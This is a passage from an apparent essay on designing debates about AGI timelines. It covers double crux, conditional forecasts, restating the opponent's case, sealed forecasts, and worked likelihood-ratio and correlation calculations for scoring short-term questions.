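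Even forecasting specialists can misreport what an answer means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panelists would say that AI most resembled a "rapid" scenario in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. A panelist who gave rapid progress no chance, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose that scenario, would have answered 25%. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* now carries a correction, which a reader credits largely to titotal.

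### Linking the questions to AGI

The parties also need to say what the answers would mean for their AGI forecasts. Double crux, a technique taught by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), can help them work this out. Two people who disagree about one claim look for a second claim that they also disagree about, chosen so that each would change their mind about the first if they turned out to be wrong about the second. They define their terms, separately list the claims their views depend on (their cruxes), compare the lists and repeat the search until they reach a claim they can check.

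CFAR contrasts this openness with public political debate, where people gain by hiding what their views depend on. It also admits that finding cruxes is the weakest part of its method. A handbook version, Sabien's *Double Crux*, labels its claims "Preliminary/tentative".

If no single fact would change both forecasters' minds, they can use conditional forecasts instead. Suppose one forecaster, B, gives AGI a 10% chance by 2035 and gives a short-term question a 20% chance of resolving "yes". If B would move to 30% after a "yes", B must move to 5% after a "no", because 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. A moderator can check this arithmetic on the spot. If B would stay at 10% either way, the question does not test B's timeline, and the parties should replace it.

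Nobody yet knows whether people change their forecasts as much as they predict they will. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when their questions start to resolve in 2030.

### Stating the other side's case

Before the event, organisers can find misunderstandings like Ball and Weil's by asking each side to write out the other's case and revise it until the other side accepts it. An opponent might refuse to accept any version, so the moderator should be able to end the exchange after two or three attempts.

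Researchers call a similar exercise the Ideological Turing Test. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, used it to measure how accurately people could present their opponents' arguments on three divisive topics in Britain. According to Product on Purpose's summary, *Ideological Turing Test*, 54% to 71% of attempts passed. People who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational, but the study could not show that taking the test caused this.

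In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people argue for their own side or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing. According to Product on Purpose, writing for the other side initially reduced hostility the most, by 0.45 standard deviations, but the effect had faded several weeks later.

How a moderator asks debaters to consider the other side seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* describes experiments in which imagining an opponent's perspective could make people less open to the opponent's view, because the arguments they came up with appealed to the opponent's values and not their own. Listing arguments for the other side seemed to make people more receptive. A moderator should therefore ask for the opponent's reasons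 and evidence, without asking anyone to imagine being the opponent. None of these experiments measured whether people became better forecasters.

### Writing first and speaking second

The 2023 debate on pausing AI was a series of essays with written replies. Rob Bensinger's *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023) began by listing the points on which he agreed with David Manheim, including the need to pause large training runs through an international agreement. Timeline debaters could start the same way and save their speaking time for what remains in dispute. Writing also gives each side time to check calculations. Narayanan did not have that time in the Bankless debate.

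The spoken part can then cover one claim at a time. At his event in June 2026, Shapira split his argument into three claims: that superintelligence is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first such systems, and that the outcome would be lethal even if they succeeded. Only the first concerns timelines, and the Munk Debate had mixed it with the others.

When a speaker says "probably" or "soon", the moderator should ask for a probability and a date. If the speaker hesitates, the moderator can offer a choice between winning $100 if the event happens and winning $100 if they draw a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 60 of them red. Someone who prefers the bag gives the event less than a 60% chance. The moderator can then change the number of red balls to narrow the estimate.

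The table compares four existing formats that a timeline debate could borrow from. An argument map is a diagram that shows each claim with its objections and the replies to them.

| Format | Steps it could supply | Does it produce probabilities? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double crux | 3 and 4 | Sometimes | The two sides may share no crux |
| Essays with replies | 6 | Rarely | Each writer may define the subject differently |
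| Argument map | 6 and 9 | No | It records that an objection has a reply, not whether the reply is good |
| Least impressive task | 3 | Only if the moderator asks for them | It tests only the sceptic |

### After the debate

Both sides should privately record their forecasts again before they see any audience vote. For each change, they should say whether an argument, a correction or outside news caused it. The institute's 2023 project collected such reasons, which helped separate the effect of policy news from the effect of the discussion.

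The organiser then publishes the sealed forecasts, the conditional forecasts, the written exchange and any code. The parties should agree at the start that the organiser will publish these whatever the outcome.

The parties should name someone to resolve the questions and a substitute in case that person drops out. They should also agree on a rule for voiding questions that turn out to be ambiguous, and set a date to meet again soon after most of the questions are due to resolve.

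The second meeting matters because researchers rarely concede defeat. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. None thought the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their mind enough. Isch, Tetlock and Clark recommend recording beliefs and their implications in advance, which makes it harder to hold on to a position that the evidence contradicts.

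### Scoring five questions

Suppose A expects AGI around 2030 and B expects it around 2050. They agree to forecast five yes-or-no questions that will resolve within two years. A gives each question a 70% chance of resolving yes, and B gives each 20%.

Each question that comes true favours A by 0.70/0.20, or 3.5 to 1. Each one that does not come true gives a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, which favours B by about 2.7 to 1. If four come true and one does not, and the questions are independent given each view, the combined ratio is 3.5⁴ × 0.375, or about 56 to 1 for A.

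| Questions that come true | Likelihood ratio | Chance of this result on A's view | Chance on B's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 135 to 1 for B | 0.2% | 33% |
| 1 | 14 to 1 for B | 2.8% | 41% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 for B | 13% | 20% |
| 3 | 6 to 1 for A | 31% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 56 to 1 for A | 36% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 525 to 1 for A | 17% | 0.03% |

A listener who had trusted A and B equally would now assign a 98% probability to A's view of the next two years. A also has the better average Brier score, 0.17 compared with B's 0.52.

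The result could still favour the wrong side. If A's probabilities are right, there is a 16% chance that two or fewer questions resolve yes, which would favour B. If B's are right, there is a 6% chance that three or more do, which would favour A.

### When the questions share a cause

The figure of 56 to 1 assumes that neither side would change its probability for one question after learning the answer to another. B would still have to give the second question 20% after the answer to the first turned out to be yes. But if all five questions depend on, say, whether AI can work reliably for several days without help, B would probably raise its probabilities for the rest.

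Suppose B would raise their forecast on the second question to 60% and A would raise theirs to 85%. A second success would then favour A by only 0.85/0.60, or 1.4 to 1. The next table repeats the calculation for different strengths of correlation. It uses the beta-binomial model, a standard way to represent yes-or-no outcomes that share a cause.

| Correlation between questions | Chance of a second success after the first (A, B) | Ratio for A from four successes | Ratio for A after the one failure |
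|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70%, 20% | 150 to 1 | 56 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 76%, 36% | 19 to 1 | 7.3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 85%, 60% | 7 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 1, among the four that came true | 100%, 100% | 3.5 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

In the last row, the four successes were bound to happen together, so they count as a single question. The fifth did not come true, so it must be a separate question. Even a correlation of 0.2 removes most of the apparent evidence.

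Before any question resolves, the parties can estimate the correlation between outcomes by asking each other how a success on one question would change their probabilities for the others. They can reduce the correlation by choosing questions whose outcomes depend on different causes, such as one about revenue, one about robots and one about learning unfamiliar games.

### Why a short-term win may say little about the AGI date

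Winning on these questions supports A's view of the next two years, but A's AGI date also depends on what happens afterwards. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a score of 100% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 would not show that a system is AGI. On that view, a high score would show some progress, though several more years of low scores would show that progress was slow. A sceptic who had said this beforehand could lose a bet on the test and keep a late AGI date without contradicting themselves.

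We can calculate the effect on a listener. Suppose the listener trusts A and B equally about the next two years. If B is right about those years, the listener gives AGI a 10% chance by 2035. If A is right about them, the chance depends on whether early success leads quickly to AGI. A's account of that step implies 80% and B's implies 20%, and the listener trusts both accounts equally, which makes 50%. The listener therefore begins with a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10).

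After a result that counts as evidence of 56 to 1, the listener should move to 49%. If the questions have a correlation of 0.5, the same result counts as evidence of 2.6 to 1, and the listener should move only to 39%. Further wins on similar questions could never take the listener above 50%, because those questions don't test the later step.

Some questions should therefore come as close to that step as possible. Kokotajlo and Erdil's test of whether AI can replace the engineers on Kokotajlo's own experiments is a good model, since it concerns a whole job. Each side's conditional forecasts would show in advance how much it thinks such a question matters.

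### Choosing the debaters

The debaters need to disagree about the next two years as well as about the AGI date, or they will have no short-term questions to score. They should also rely on different evidence, so that each can catch the other's errors. A forecaster who refuses to give probabilities can't take part in this procedure.

Recruiting through friends can narrow the range of views. McCaslin and colleagues wanted experts with every combination of short or long timelines and high or low estimates of AI risk, but they recruited through their funders and their own networks. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk of extinction by 2100 above 10% and only one below 1%. The researchers added three superforecasters with lower estimates to balance the group. A timeline debate might likewise need a third participant whose forecast is spread over several decades.

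The scholars surveyed by Isch and colleagues advised choosing a curious, respectful opponent and bringing in a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust. Arbiters sometimes paused heated meetings or negotiated with each side in separate email threads. If a leading advocate declines, Isch and his co-authors suggest recruiting a less central colleague, who may also have less to lose by changing position.

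### What the procedure costs

A full version takes far longer than a public debate. Participants in the institute's 2023 project typically spent dozens of hours each, and Rosenberg and colleagues moderated about 35 one-hour calls. Writing questions also takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend that future projects develop only one or two questions from each interview.

Most of the 29 scholars surveyed by Isch and colleagues found adversarial collaboration harder than their usual research, but 27 would do it again, nine of them only in particular circumstances. These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because all 29 scholars came from projects that were finished or nearly finished, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Many teams dropped out of an adversarial collaboration contest that Scott Alexander ran on his blog in 2019.

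Organisers with less time could leave out the restatements and the spoken debate. They would lose most of the explanation of why the two sides disagree, but the definition, the sealed forecasts, the questions and the named resolver would be enough to score and compare their forecasts.

Drop-out is a bigger threat to the score, because a debater whose forecasts are going badly has a reason to leave. The organiser can remove most of the advantage of leaving by publishing both sealed forecasts as soon as the questions are fixed. The resolver can then score a debater's forecasts even if the debater withdraws before the second meeting.
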